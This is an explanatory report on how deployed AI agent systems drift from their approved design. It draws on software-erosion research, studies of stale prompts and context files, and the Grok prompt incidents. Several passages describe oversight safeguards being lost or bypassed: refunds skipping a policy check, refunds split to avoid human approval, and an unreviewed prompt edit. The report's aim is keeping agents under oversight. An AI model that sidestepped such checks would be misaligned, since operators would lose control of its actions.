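# How deployed AI agent systems drift away from their approved design

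## What does it mean for a deployed agent to drift from its approved design?

An AI agent system is a language model together with the instructions, tools, memory, permissions, checks and people through which it acts. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent also looks up records, sends messages, edits files or moves money, usually over several steps and with some freedom in choosing them. Since a mistake can cost someone money or expose their data, many organisations review an agent system before deploying it. Someone with authority reads a description of the system, including its safeguards, and accepts it as the approved design. The running system is what operates at a given moment, including whatever it has saved since it started. Drift is any growing difference between the approved design and the running system, whether deliberate or not.

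A fictional online shop has a customer-support agent that reads customers' messages. The agent has three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. Every refund must first pass a policy check, a component that allows or refuses an action before the agent carries it out. A person approves any refund above $200, and the software logs every tool call. This arrangement is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes an example agent that tracks orders and starts refunds, and it lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight until the agent has proved reliable. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise includes payments above a preset amount among the points where an agent should stop for approval.

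### The parts of an agent system

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its state and applies its checks. It combines the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions to the model), the definitions of the three tools, the conversation so far and any saved notes about this customer, and sends the text to the model, which usually runs on a supplier's computers. The model returns a request to call the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The harness passes the request to the policy check, requires a person's approval if the amount is above $200, calls the payment service, writes a log entry and gives the result back to the model. The model then returns a request to send an email. Every step depends on something that someone can change, often a different person for each step.

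| Part | What kind of thing it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Held by an outside supplier | The supplier, or the shop by picking another |
| System prompt | Text | Anyone at the shop with edit access |
| Tool definitions (name, description and input format of each tool) | Text, sometimes written by an outsider | Whoever runs the tool |
| The tools themselves | Code, the shop's own or a supplier's | The shop's engineers, the payment company, the email company |
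| Harness | Code, often built on outside packages | The shop's engineers and the packages' maintainers |
| Policy check and permissions | Code plus settings | Engineers, administrators |
| Logging | Code plus settings | Engineers, administrators |
| Memory, conversation history, saved approvals | Saved state | The agent itself, its users, the harness |
| Approvers | People | Managers, staff turnover, habit |

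How many parts of an agent to count depends partly on the purpose. OpenAI names the model, tools and instructions as the three core parts. IMDA lists eight, including controls and logging, which it added only in the May 2026 version, after comments from more than 60 companies. The longer list is better for studying drift, because under the shorter one, switching off a support agent's log would not count as changing the agent.

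The kinds in the middle column also overlap. Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, read the source code of three open harnesses for coding agents. In DeepSeek's harness, nearly everything is a plugin. Even the main loop, which alternates between model and tools, is a row in a configuration file, so an administrator could replace it without changing code. LangChain's maintainers withdrew their harness's built-in base prompt and cut the standard prose about how to use tools. A team that had built on that package would have received different instructions by upgrading, without writing any itself. Tools also make the kinds harder to separate. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting to tools that other parties run. If the shop's order lookup came from a warehouse company's MCP server, the model would read a tool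 description that the shop didn't write.

Saved state is probably the easiest part to overlook, because no file in the code repository shows it. *CordisBench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the effects of such changes, gives a small example in which two plugins alter the same setting. Each plugin records the existing value when it starts and restores that value when it stops. If the newer plugin stops first, the setting returns to its original value. If the older one stops first, the setting ends up at the value the older plugin had chosen, even though neither is still running. Memory can change more gradually. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term memory drift for stored knowledge that moves away from the truth, for instance when an agent summarises its own summaries and loses a little each time. Reviewers therefore can't determine what the running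 system is by reading its code. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a required relationship between parts as a property of the running system and its history.

### Intended and implemented architecture

Software engineers faced this problem decades before agents existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) defines an architecture as a set of elements, a form and a rationale. The elements process data, hold data or connect other elements. The form is the set of constraints on the elements, weighted by importance. The rationale is the reasoning behind the elements and the form. In the shop, the refund tool is an element, "the check comes before the refund" belongs to the form, and the shop's reason for choosing $200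 is the rationale.

Perry and Wolf then distinguish two ways an evolving system develops problems. Architectural erosion comes from violating the architecture, which they compare to removing a load-bearing wall. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. People add things without regard to its form, which makes the form less clear and the system hard to adapt. Drift rarely causes a disaster by itself, but it makes violations much easier because people can no longer see which parts of the architecture are essential.

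If an engineer at the shop adds a "goodwill credit" that pays customers through a route with no policy check, that is erosion. Suppose instead that over a year various people add paragraphs to the system prompt, three of which restate the refund rule in slightly different words. Every safeguard still works, but the next person to tidy the prompt can't tell which sentence matters and may delete the wrong one. Perry and Wolf would call the additions drift and the deletion, if it breaks a rule of the design, erosion. Drift in the broad sense defined at the start covers both.

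Later writers introduced more terms. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 108 studies from 1992 to 2024 and found that they used erosion, decay, degradation and aging for overlapping ideas. From 2009 onward, the definitions widened to include lost intentions, poor maintenance and declining quality. The review counts 27 studies that define erosion as a gap between the planned and the implemented architecture, and no more than seven for any other definition of erosion. *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls the two sides of that gap the intended architecture (also planned, as-designed or prescriptive) and the implemented architecture (also as-built, as-realized or descriptive). For an agent system, the approved design is an intended architecture that someone has signed off, and the running system is the implemented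 architecture plus its saved state.

Li and colleagues take the intended architecture to mean the one people want now, which may differ from the one they first wrote down. New requirements can change what they want. By the same reasoning, drift in an agent system is distance from the *currently* approved design. If the shop's risk manager raises the approval limit to $300, records the decision and the engineers change the setting, the system has not drifted. It has drifted if an engineer changes the setting without the manager's approval, or if the manager lowers the limit to $100 and nobody updates the software.

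A team can want a change that hasn't been approved, though. Its members may all agree informally that $500 would be a more sensible limit. Until someone with authority has reviewed that limit, a system that runs at $500 has drifted, because the people who rely on the approval weren't part of the team's agreement.

The older definition of erosion fits agents badly in one respect. Li and colleagues define erosion as a downward tendency in the health of the system, so they do not count a rule that is broken for one or two versions and then repaired. That seems right for maintainability, which usually suffers slowly. But if a faulty release bypasses the shop's policy check for a single afternoon, repairing it does not reverse the refunds already issued, and the system does not match its approved design until the fault is fixed.

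### The support agent's design as five claims

A description can serve as a yardstick only if someone can compare the system with it. "The agent handles refunds responsibly" is no use for that. The shop's approved design comes down to five claims:

1. The agent can call exactly three tools: order lookup, refund and email.
2. No refund goes out unless the policy check has already allowed that refund.
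3. No refund above $200 goes out unless a person has approved that refund.
4. Every tool call leaves an entry in the log.
5. The model, the system prompt and the tool definitions are the versions on record at approval.

Each claim has a fairly simple test. The test for claim 1 is to list the tools that the harness makes available to the model. For claims 2 and 3, it is to match every payment to an earlier decision by the check and, for large payments, to one by a person as well. The test for claim 4 has to start from the payment company's records, because gaps in the log can't be found from the log alone. For claim 5, it is to compare the current versions with a baseline, which is a fixed record of every part of the system. This comparison is easy for text the shop holds itself but harder for a model held by a supplier.

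Whether a system still matches its approved design can depend on small words in the claims. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, guardrails (checks on what goes into or comes out of the model) run at the same time as the agent by default and raise an error if they find a problem. OpenAI calls this optimistic execution. If the shop moved its policy check into such a guardrail, someone reading a diagram of the system would still see a policy check and notice nothing wrong. But a refund could go out before the check had finished, which would violate claim 2 because of the word "already". Similarly, the words "that refund" in claim 3 rule out relying on a general permission that an approver gave last month and the harness saved.

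The five claims leave out a lot, such as the tone of the emails and the order in which the agent asks questions. This follows Perry and Wolf's advice to specify only the constraints needed at the architectural level and to separate what is load-bearing from what is decoration. A design with two hundred claims would be out of date by the end of the week, and people would learn to ignore the alarms. The opposite risk is leaving out something important. For example, none of the five claims prohibits the agent from emailing one customer's address to another.

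### Three things that share the word "drift"

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers, describe the common terminology of the field as nascent. "Drift" is a good example. Writers use it for a changed system, for changed behaviour of an unchanged system, and for a changed environment. IMDA's list of events that should trigger a review has nearly the same division: technical triggers such as a model update, performance triggers such as anomalous behaviour, and environmental triggers such as a new business context. (It also has regulatory triggers. A new law doesn't alter the agent, but it may alter what anyone ought to approve.)

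The distinction matters most for safety documents, which are any records that others rely on for safety. One kind is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety documents typically describe the system, report its test results and state assumptions about its use. Any of these can become false while the others stay true.

The description becomes false when the system changes. The change may be visible, such as the addition of a fourth tool, or it may leave no trace at the shop. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, lists new model versions, edited prompt templates, altered retrieval pipelines and updated document collections as changes that can shift behaviour without any visible change to the surrounding product's code. A product can therefore pass its tests, degrade later and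 lose its claim to validated performance, which in a regulated field may mean a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) concludes that an agent has no stable final state because suppliers control the models. The change does not have to make things worse. If an engineer lowers the shop's limit to $100 without telling anyone, customers' money is arguably safer, but the document is still wrong, and the staff who approve refunds have more requests to read than anyone planned for.

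Drift is harder to define when a system's behaviour changes but the system itself does not. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same input can produce different behaviour, as Rao and colleagues note. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift" and attributes it to random sampling and the infrastructure that serves the model. It reserves "behavioural drift" for progressive change over time. Baseline variation stays around a fixed point and does not grow, so "drift" is a poor name for it. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the word in the progressive sense, for agents whose work gets worse over long interactions, though its cases are projections rather than observations.

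Whether a system that gets worse with use has changed depends on what counts as part of the system. An agent may have a fuller memory in its thousandth conversation than in its first. This report counts memory as part of the system, so that agent has changed, which is drift in the first sense. One practical test is to restore every part to the baseline, including memory, and run the same cases several times. If the old behaviour returns, the cause is probably something in the saved state or the settings.

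Behaviour of this kind undermines the claim about test results. Suppose the shop's safety document states that the agent declined every ineligible refund in testing. That remains true of the test, but readers take it as a forecast, and the same agent may grant the same requests next week. Claims 2 and 3 are less affected by the model's inconsistency because they rely on checks outside the model. They hold for any request the model makes, as long as the harness enforces them.

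A changed environment leaves the system alone and alters the world around it. Machine learning has exact terms for two versions of this, which *From Determinism to Delegation* sets out. Let $x$ be an input, here a customer's message, and $y$ the correct response. Data drift is a change in which inputs arrive:

$$P_{\text{prod}}(x) \neq P_{\text{train}}(x)$$

Concept drift is a change in which response is correct for a given input:

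$$P_{\text{prod}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

Here "prod" stands for production, the system in real use, and "train" for the data that shaped the model. If the shop opens in Portugal and starts to receive messages in Portuguese, that is data drift. If it extends its return period from 30 days to 60, the correct answer to the same message about a six-week-old kettle changes, and that is concept drift. When an agent is built on a bought-in model, the deployer knows little about the training distribution. The shop can instead compare production messages with the cases it used to test the agent before approval.

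A change in the environment can invalidate a safety case even when every claim in the design stays true. Suppose customers discover that refunds of $200 or less don't need a person's approval, and some begin to claim back a $600 order as three $200 refunds. Each refund is within the limit, so the policy check allows it, the log records it, and no approver is notified. The agent's components and settings are exactly as approved, and all five claims are still true. But if the shop's safety case relied on a person seeing every large loss, it no longer holds.

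## What has research on ordinary software found?

Research on how programs decay in use dates to the 1970s, when Meir Lehman began to formulate what he called laws of software evolution. According to one law, a program used in the real world becomes less satisfactory to its users unless people keep changing it. According to another, those changes make the program more complex unless someone works to reduce the complexity. In *Software Aging* (1994), David Parnas described two ways for software to age. Its owners may fail to adapt it to new needs, or people who don't understand the original design may change it. Parnas called such changes "ignorant surgery". After enough of them, even the original designers no longer understand the program. Both accounts imply that freezing a system won't prevent the problem, because the needs it serves will still change.

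### Symptoms, causes and consequences

Li and colleagues mapped much of the later research. They searched seven databases and 21 journals, conferences and workshops for work published between January 2006 and May 2019, and narrowed 41,723 results to 73 studies. Sixty of those had only academic authors. A mapping study counts what researchers have written about, so its totals don't measure how often something happens in companies.

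The symptoms fall into four groups. Structural symptoms include parts that depend on one another in a circle. Violations occur when the code contains a connection the design forbids or lacks one it requires. Quality symptoms include more defects and falling productivity. The last group appears when people try to change the system and one small edit forces many others. A manager can notice rising defects or slow changes without looking at the design, but by then the structure has probably been poor for a while.

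Of the 73 studies, 47 give causes, which Li and colleagues sorted into 13 categories. Technical causes appear in 34 studies and non-technical ones in 18, with 11 studies naming both. The largest category is "architecture violation", with 18 studies. This is nearly circular, since most definitions of erosion in the review describe it as a violation of the intended architecture. The more useful categories explain why people violate the architecture. Ten studies cite deadline pressure, ten cite missing documentation, and ten cite new requirements that conflict with the old design or with each other. Other causes include knowledge lost when staff leave, poor training, and misunderstandings between people. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-technical causes deserve as much attention as the technical ones.

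Erosion mostly affects maintenance. Eroded systems are harder to modify, test, reuse and understand, and ten studies mention higher costs. Only two studies list reliability among the qualities that suffer, and only one lists security. One study describes a worsening cycle in which new staff can't understand the eroded system, so the work falls back on the original developers, who may leave under the strain.

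These effects can take a long time to appear. Li and colleagues describe an "incubation period" in which a system performs well although its internal structure has already eroded. They present gradual erosion as a conjecture, though, and note that erosion can also be fast, for example when a new component ignores the rules for how modules communicate.

### Deadlines and documents

Interviews show how drift happens in everyday work. Ali, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Architecture consistency*, interviewed 19 experienced software engineers. One described a developer with a deadline who makes whatever call will work and ships the result. Another said architectural consistency is "probably the last thing on their mind". A third worked on a code base so large that colleagues read database tables directly when they should have gone through an interface. Five of the 19 said that knowledge of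 the architecture was not well distributed in their teams.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2021), much the same group that made the mapping study, also studied practitioners' views. For *Understanding Architecture Erosion*, they searched six online developer communities, found 80 relevant posts among 6,074 results, and then surveyed ten of the people involved and interviewed four. The developers attributed erosion largely to non-technical factors, as the academic literature does. Because the researchers looked for people who were already discussing erosion, the study is better evidence about its causes than about how common it is.

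A design can also go out of date even when everyone follows it. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Software Architecture in Practice*, interviewed 32 practitioners from 21 organisations, many of whom said that requirements change in ways nobody can predict. For example, the number of users may grow past the original assumption, or the industry may change its rules. One developer suggested designing only for the next one to three years. A document that describes such a design will stay accurate for about as long unless someone revises it.

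*Perceptions of 395 Developers on Software Architecture's Documentation and Conformance*, by Melo, Santos and colleagues, surveyed developers about their architecture documents and conformance checks. According to the summary in Ghimire and Damian's *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), the documents were mostly incomplete, informal and outdated, and developers seldom checked code against them, let alone automatically. *Welche Architekturdokumentation wollen Entwickler?*, Naab and Rost's survey of 147 industrial participants, reports that many companies have no architecture documentation, or have some that developers find inadequate. These surveys record opinions, so they can't show how much any particular document differed from its system.

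### What companies found in their own systems

In *The Loss of Architectural Knowledge during System Evolution*, Feilkas, Ratiu and Jürgens measured how far three business systems at the reinsurance company Munich Re had drifted from their intended design. The company considered all three successful and of good quality. Outside contractors had developed them, and two no longer had any of their original developers working on them.

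The researchers turned each design document into a machine-readable list of components and permitted dependencies, which are places where one piece of code uses another. A program compared the list with the code, and the researchers took the mismatches to the developers, who decided whether the code or the document was wrong. Where the document was wrong, the researchers corrected the list and ran the comparison again. After two to four rounds, each team accepted that its list accurately described the intended architecture.

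| System | Dependencies in the code | Not permitted by the document | Of these, document at fault | Of these, code at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,254 | 994 (12%) | 90% | 10% |
| B | 4,385 | 376 (9%) | 72% | 28% |
| C | 5,388 | 1,039 (19%) | 88% | 12% |

Each system had roughly a hundred real violations, between 1% and 2.5% of its dependencies. Much more of the gap came from changes that the developers considered legitimate but nobody had written down. Nearly all the corrections loosened the rules, so the documents had made the systems look tidier and more modular than they were.

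The percentages depend on how people write the design down. The first comparison for system C found 2,238 mismatches, or 42% of all dependencies. More than half of them, 1,199, came from a single decision to use a technique that connects screens directly to stored data, and they disappeared once the researchers added a permission for it. Feilkas and colleagues attribute system B's higher share of violations to its design document, which was the most detailed and restrictive. By the same logic, a vague document would produce very few violations, because almost any system would conform to it.

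The developers were also judging their own systems. Some questions about the intended architecture led to lively arguments, and the team had to settle on an answer. Feilkas and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer might differ from what was actually intended. The share of mismatches that they attributed to the documents may therefore be somewhat too high.

*Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, by Buckley, Ali and colleagues, looked at whether anyone repairs the violations, using five systems at four financial companies. The systems ranged from 38,000 to 2.2 million lines of code. The participants were four architects responsible for their systems and one senior developer. Each spent one to two hours with a tool that builds a reflexion model, which compares the architect's diagram with the dependencies in the code. They found 20 apparent violations between parts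 of their systems, though some turned out to be mistakes in matching code to the diagram. One violation can involve a lot of code. In one of the smaller systems, four violations involved 154 separate dependencies.

Four to seven months later, the researchers interviewed the participants again. Nobody had removed more than half of the violations, two had removed none, and nobody planned to deal with the rest. Violations that disappeared when the architect edited the diagram also counted as removed. Three participants changed the diagram after the session or tried out a change to it, and only one changed any code.

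Earlier detection did not help by itself. In *Assessing architectural drift in commercial software development*, Rosik, Le Gear and colleagues (2011) followed a commercial system while a small, informal team was building it. The system diverged from its design during the first implementation, before any long period of maintenance. Buckley and colleagues add that the study ran for two years at IBM, with a check every four or five months, and that the team removed no violations as a result of the checks. The method also hid some of the inconsistencies it was meant to reveal.

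Other companies did better. Buckley and colleagues describe one that made checks a standard part of its work on a family of related products and had a formal process for removing the inconsistencies they found. The number of inconsistencies fell over the products' lifetime. Ghimire and Damian cite a case in which the check ran as part of the automatic build and test after each code change, known as continuous integration, and developers could fix violations before each release. At Munich Re, Feilkas and colleagues added their comparison to the nightly build after about five days of initial work per project. Several weeks later, developers were still looking at the results every morning. In system A, the description continued to match the code for the year or so that the researchers remained in contact, but the architecture changed only four times in that period.

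None of these was a controlled experiment, and a company that adopts a formal process probably cares more about architecture to begin with. But in the successful cases, unlike in the IBM team and the five financial systems, people either learned of a violation soon after someone introduced it or had a process that obliged them to act on it.

### Why known violations stay

The engineers Ali and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons for not fixing violations. The harm a violation does is hard to state in a form that senior management will accept. One engineer guessed that 20% of development time went on compensating for a poor platform. Another thought that the benefits of good architecture might take ten or twenty years to show. Customers don't see the architecture, so new features tend to take priority over work on it.

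Two engineers also said their colleagues were afraid to touch the code because a change in one place broke something in another. Once a forbidden connection exists, other code comes to rely on it, and removing it means finding and changing all of that code. An organisation may reasonably prefer a known flaw in working software to an unknown one in its replacement. These interviews predate coding agents, which may have made editing easier, but it's less clear that they have made it easier to know what an edit will break.

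Participants in the study by Buckley and colleagues gave similar reasons for leaving violations in place. They lacked people and time, new functions had priority, and the violations had become too embedded. The one repair to the code faced none of these obstacles. The architect had written much of the code himself, the offending calls were all in one area, and the right interface already existed. He also said that this violation "particularly offends" him, and most violations don't have someone so motivated to fix them.

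### When the document is what needs repair

Changing a design diagram to match the code is sometimes cheating, but the Munich Re study contains a clear case where the document needed correcting. The design of system A said that the user interface must never read stored data directly and must go through the business components. The developers found that those components don't exist yet at startup, so the interface has to read some data itself, which the designers had overlooked. Making the code follow the document would have broken the program, and the designers would presumably have allowed the exception.

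In the same system, developers had started database transactions through the wrong interface because they didn't know which component to use. This caused unnecessary transactions and significantly reduced performance. The rule was sound, so the code needed to be fixed. An automatic comparison would show both cases as forbidden dependencies. To tell them apart, people had to know why the rule existed. Perry and Wolf called this part of a design the rationale, and it is the part teams lose most easily.

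Two architects at the financial companies changed their models for a reason that falls between these cases. One architect's team insisted that the system would be too slow unless calls bypassed the interfaces. The architect agreed that performance mattered more and recorded the new arrangement. That seems legitimate, since someone responsible for the design weighed one goal against another. A third architect accepted a violation because it was widespread, would take effort to remove and did not harm the stated goals. The last reason is a good one, but the first two show only that the repair would take a lot of work, and a missing safeguard can be as widespread as a harmless shortcut.

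Unlike most of the architects in these studies, the online shop's engineers are not responsible for the design they would be editing. Before they can skip a slow policy check for regular customers, whoever accepted the risk of a wrong refund has to accept the new risk, and the earlier test results might no longer support accepting it.

### What carries over to agents

None of the industrial studies covered an agent system. Their findings can be applied to agents to the extent that the causes of drift are the same, and the argument for doing so is strongest when people are the cause. Suppose the shop's engineers need a way to resend failed refunds before a holiday sale. A new colleague copies an old script that calls the payment service directly, not knowing that this skips the policy check in front of the refund tool. The script works, but some refunds now go out unchecked. Deadline pressure,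 copied code, staff turnover and ignorance of the intended route all appear in the studies of ordinary software, and using a language model does not make them less likely.

People who run agent systems probably neglect their documents too, but the effect is different. At Munich Re, developers rarely opened an outdated design document. In an agent system, some of the text that describes the system also directs it. Ghimire and Damian point out that a coding agent starts every session without memory of the project and treats its context file (the text file of instructions it reads at the start) as true. If a description mentions a folder that doesn't exist, a person will ask a colleague about it, while an agent may simply act on the error. Outdated text can therefore do harm every day. Correcting it also changes the running system, as when someone at the shop updates a sentence about refunds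 in the system prompt.

Other findings depend on the assumption that source code determines how a system behaves. The counts from Munich Re and the financial companies all come from programs that read code and list its dependencies. Even in these studies, the assumption did not fully hold. Feilkas and colleagues did not analyse dependencies that code creates only while it runs. Three of the five participants in the Buckley study wanted to include components from other suppliers or connections that the system sets up while running, and one couldn't see how the tool would capture events from software his company didn't own.

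The situation these participants found awkward is normal in an agent system. A scan of the shop's code can show that the harness can call the refund tool, but not whether a particular message will lead to a refund, because that depends on the model's output. The scan is still useful for safeguards written in code. For example, a list of dependencies can show that the copied script reaches the payment service without passing the policy check. If the shop had instead written "always check eligibility first" in the system prompt, there would be no dependency to find. How much of the older research applies to an agent therefore depends partly on whether its designers put the safeguards in code or in the prompt.

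The older methods also rely on changes passing through version control, the system that records each edit to the code and who made it. The nightly comparison at Munich Re worked because all the developers' changes arrived in one place. A supplier's new model, a rewritten description of an outside tool or an approval that the harness saved earlier can alter a running agent without appearing in version control. Researchers have treated outside change as a minor cause of erosion in ordinary software. Li and colleagues counted three studies out of 73 that name a changed environment as a cause, and only one of those mentions outside libraries that update and stop fitting the architecture. The same causes may well apply to agents, but there is little reason to expect them in the same proportions.

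The harm also comes sooner when an agent loses a safeguard than when an insurance system loses its tidy structure. Even so, the older findings may not be too pessimistic, because organisations do not always repair faults that cost them money. The wrong transactions in system A were slowing it down while it ran, but it took the researchers' analysis to identify them as a violation.

Customers may not be much help in detecting drift either. They will complain if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but they have no reason to report a refund they weren't entitled to. The loss of a safeguard can therefore stay hidden for longer than the loss of a convenience.

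## How do changes to prompts and models alter an approved agent?

When the online shop adds a sentence to the system prompt, the model receives it with the next customer's message. The supplier may also switch the shop to a new version of the model without notice. Either change makes claim 5 of the approved design false and may alter which refunds the agent requests, even though the tools, the policy check and the log stay the same.

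### How developers edit prompts

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) is an early measurement of how prompts change. The study used a public collection of prompts from Python projects on GitHub, kept only popular, actively maintained projects, and followed each prompt through its project's history up to August 2024. It found 1,262 prompt changes in 243 repositories.

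The prompts mostly grew, with additions making up 30.1% of the edits and removals only 8.8%. When developers edited a particular component of a prompt, it was an instruction or constraint on how to do the task about 60% of the time, and almost never the task itself. The shop's prompt would probably change in the same way, with developers keeping the opening sentence about helping customers and adding more conditions for a refund beneath it.

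Of the commits (recorded sets of changes) that altered a prompt, 59.7% were part of feature development, 18.9% fixed bugs and 14.5% reorganised existing code. These shares are rough, because a language model classified the commits using a method that is only about 51% accurate. If the pattern is real, a prompt edit is usually part of a larger change, and reviewers are probably focusing on the new feature.

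Developers rarely explained prompt changes in their commit messages. Of 931 messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Only the other 62, about 7% of the total, gave any detail about what changed or why. Someone who later finds an odd sentence in a prompt will therefore rarely learn its purpose from the commit history.

Some edits made a prompt contradict itself. A language model flagged 205 possible cases, and two of the researchers confirmed 15. In one, a developer reduced the chunk size for writing code from 400 lines to 150 but left a closing line that asked for the next 400. The shop could easily make the same mistake by lowering the approval limit in one paragraph and forgetting to update an example further down.

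Little is known about whether the prompt edits worked. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to run prompts from before and after a documented change in 101 projects, but only seven had the test cases or example inputs needed to do so. The output changed as intended in four projects, stayed the same in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the more important finding is probably that an outsider couldn't check the effect of the change in the other 94.

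Most of these prompts served a single task, such as writing a database query, and did not direct an agent. Later research suggests that the same habits persist with coding agents. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the directives to agents had no stated reason. They also cite a survey by Cai and colleagues of 99 practitioners, who said they changed their rules mainly to correct an agent's errors, usually by adding another prohibition.

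### Maps and rulebooks

Ghimire and Damian studied whether the context files that coding agents read are accurate. They collected 3,602 of these files from 3,346 open-source projects and checked two kinds of claim against the code. A path claim names a file or folder, such as the folder that holds the database code. A dependency rule restricts which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries.

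The maps were mostly right. A program looked up 41,090 path claims and failed to find 5.3% of the paths, but many of these were placeholders, examples or files that exist only after someone builds the software. The researchers read a sample of 180 missing claims and found that 42% were real errors, so they estimated the true error rate at 42% of 5.3%, or about 2.2% (95% interval 1.9% to 2.6%). The figure for READMEs, the introductory documents that projects write for people, was 3.5%, which they regard as similar.

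They also replayed the history of each file. Of 44,732 path claims that were true when written, 1,151 went stale because the path later disappeared. Developers or their agents repaired 61% of the stale claims, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. Claims that weren't repaired in that commit tended to stay wrong. The 445 unrepaired claims had been stale for a median of 59 days when the observation ended. But the study followed the median claim for only 1.7 months, so it can't show how accurate such files are after several years.

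Another study makes the problem look larger. Treude and Baltes (2026) gave it the name "context rot" and, according to Ghimire and Damian's summary, found stale references to code in 23.0% of 356 repositories. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a repository counts as soon as it has one stale reference. Projects in Ghimire and Damian's sample have a median of nine path claims. If each claim had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among nine would be

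$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^9 \approx 18\%$$

The comparison is rough because in practice errors cluster in some projects, and because Treude and Baltes looked at the names of code elements rather than paths.

The results for rulebooks were worse. Ghimire and Damian found 184 dependency rules that a program could check, in 115 projects, and 33 of these rules (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. To check the rules, a language model translated each one into a list of forbidden imports (lines by which one file loads other code), the first author reviewed every translation, and an ordinary program searched the code. The real share may be higher, because the researchers reviewed 40 rules that seemed to hold and found five with a violation the program had missed.

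Most of these rules were already broken when they were written. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file. By the program's count, only four rules held at first and broke later. Several of the rules describe a plan. For example, one prohibits a user-interface library and notes that the team is actively removing it. Imports of that library fell from 132 when the rule appeared to 74 at the end of the study, so the team was making progress, but the code never complied.

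Maps probably stay accurate when rules do not because their errors are easier to notice and fix. An agent that looks for a missing folder fails visibly, which gives someone a reason to correct the map, and an agent that moves a folder can update the map as part of the same job. A rule records what the team wants, and code that breaks it still runs. Few teams check such rules automatically, and deleting a rule would mean giving up the goal behind it. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking a rule as a goal where it is one and listing the current exceptions. Otherwise, an agent may be told not to use a library but find many examples of code that uses it.

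Ghimire and Damian also asked whether commits with visible traces of a coding agent break the rules more often than other commits. Among 7,480 later commits to code that a rule covered, five of the 1,728 agent-assisted commits (0.29%) added a violation, compared with nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%). These counts are too small to settle the question, because at the lower rate the agent-assisted commits would still have produced about three violations instead of five.

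The researchers also compared the groups within each project. The odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, so the true difference could be zero or very large. The "other" group probably contains some work by agents that left no trace, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. The researchers roughly estimate that detecting a difference of this size would take about 54,000 commits.

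All of these figures concern files that describe the code an agent works on, not the agent's own deployment, such as which model it uses, which tools it can call or who approves its actions. The 2.2% therefore does not estimate how often deployed agents drift. An agent system may match its approved design even if its context file contains an outdated path, or may have lost its policy check even if the file has no errors. The distinction between maps and rulebooks is still useful for reading a system prompt. If the shop's prompt contains the sentence "every refund passes the policy check", that may be a fact about the harness or only something the author hoped was true.

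### What agents do with outdated text

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested whether agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 act on outdated lines in their instruction files. The agents followed the outdated line in two of three cases. The line had an effect only when the task led the agent to what the line described, so an error can remain harmless for a long time and then cause trouble on the first relevant request.

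The agents also rarely cited the instruction file that the outdated path came from. They did so beforehand in only two of the 133 runs that used the path, and they never opened the file, because the harness had already loaded it. An engineer reading the log would see the agent go to the wrong place for no apparent reason.

Removing the line did not always help. In one case, agents without it still used the outdated path in 20 of 80 runs because they guessed the path from the structure of the code.

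*Codified Context* (2026), an account of building one complex codebase with agents, records at least two similar errors, in which outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one, a combat specification still referred to data fields that the developers had replaced, and the agent connected the damage calculations to the old fields. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Tests might not catch a wrong sentence about refunds, particularly if the shop wrote them from that same sentence.

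### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Two incidents at xAI, whose chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X, show most clearly how a prompt change can affect a deployed system. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. According to the company statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, someone had modified the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. This person bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. xAI released its statement within about two days, but it did not name the person or say when the change ended.

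Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes a similar case from February 2025. Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change.

After the May incident, xAI promised further checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders compare one version with the next. Companies rarely publish their prompts, so *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, used leaked and reconstructed ones.

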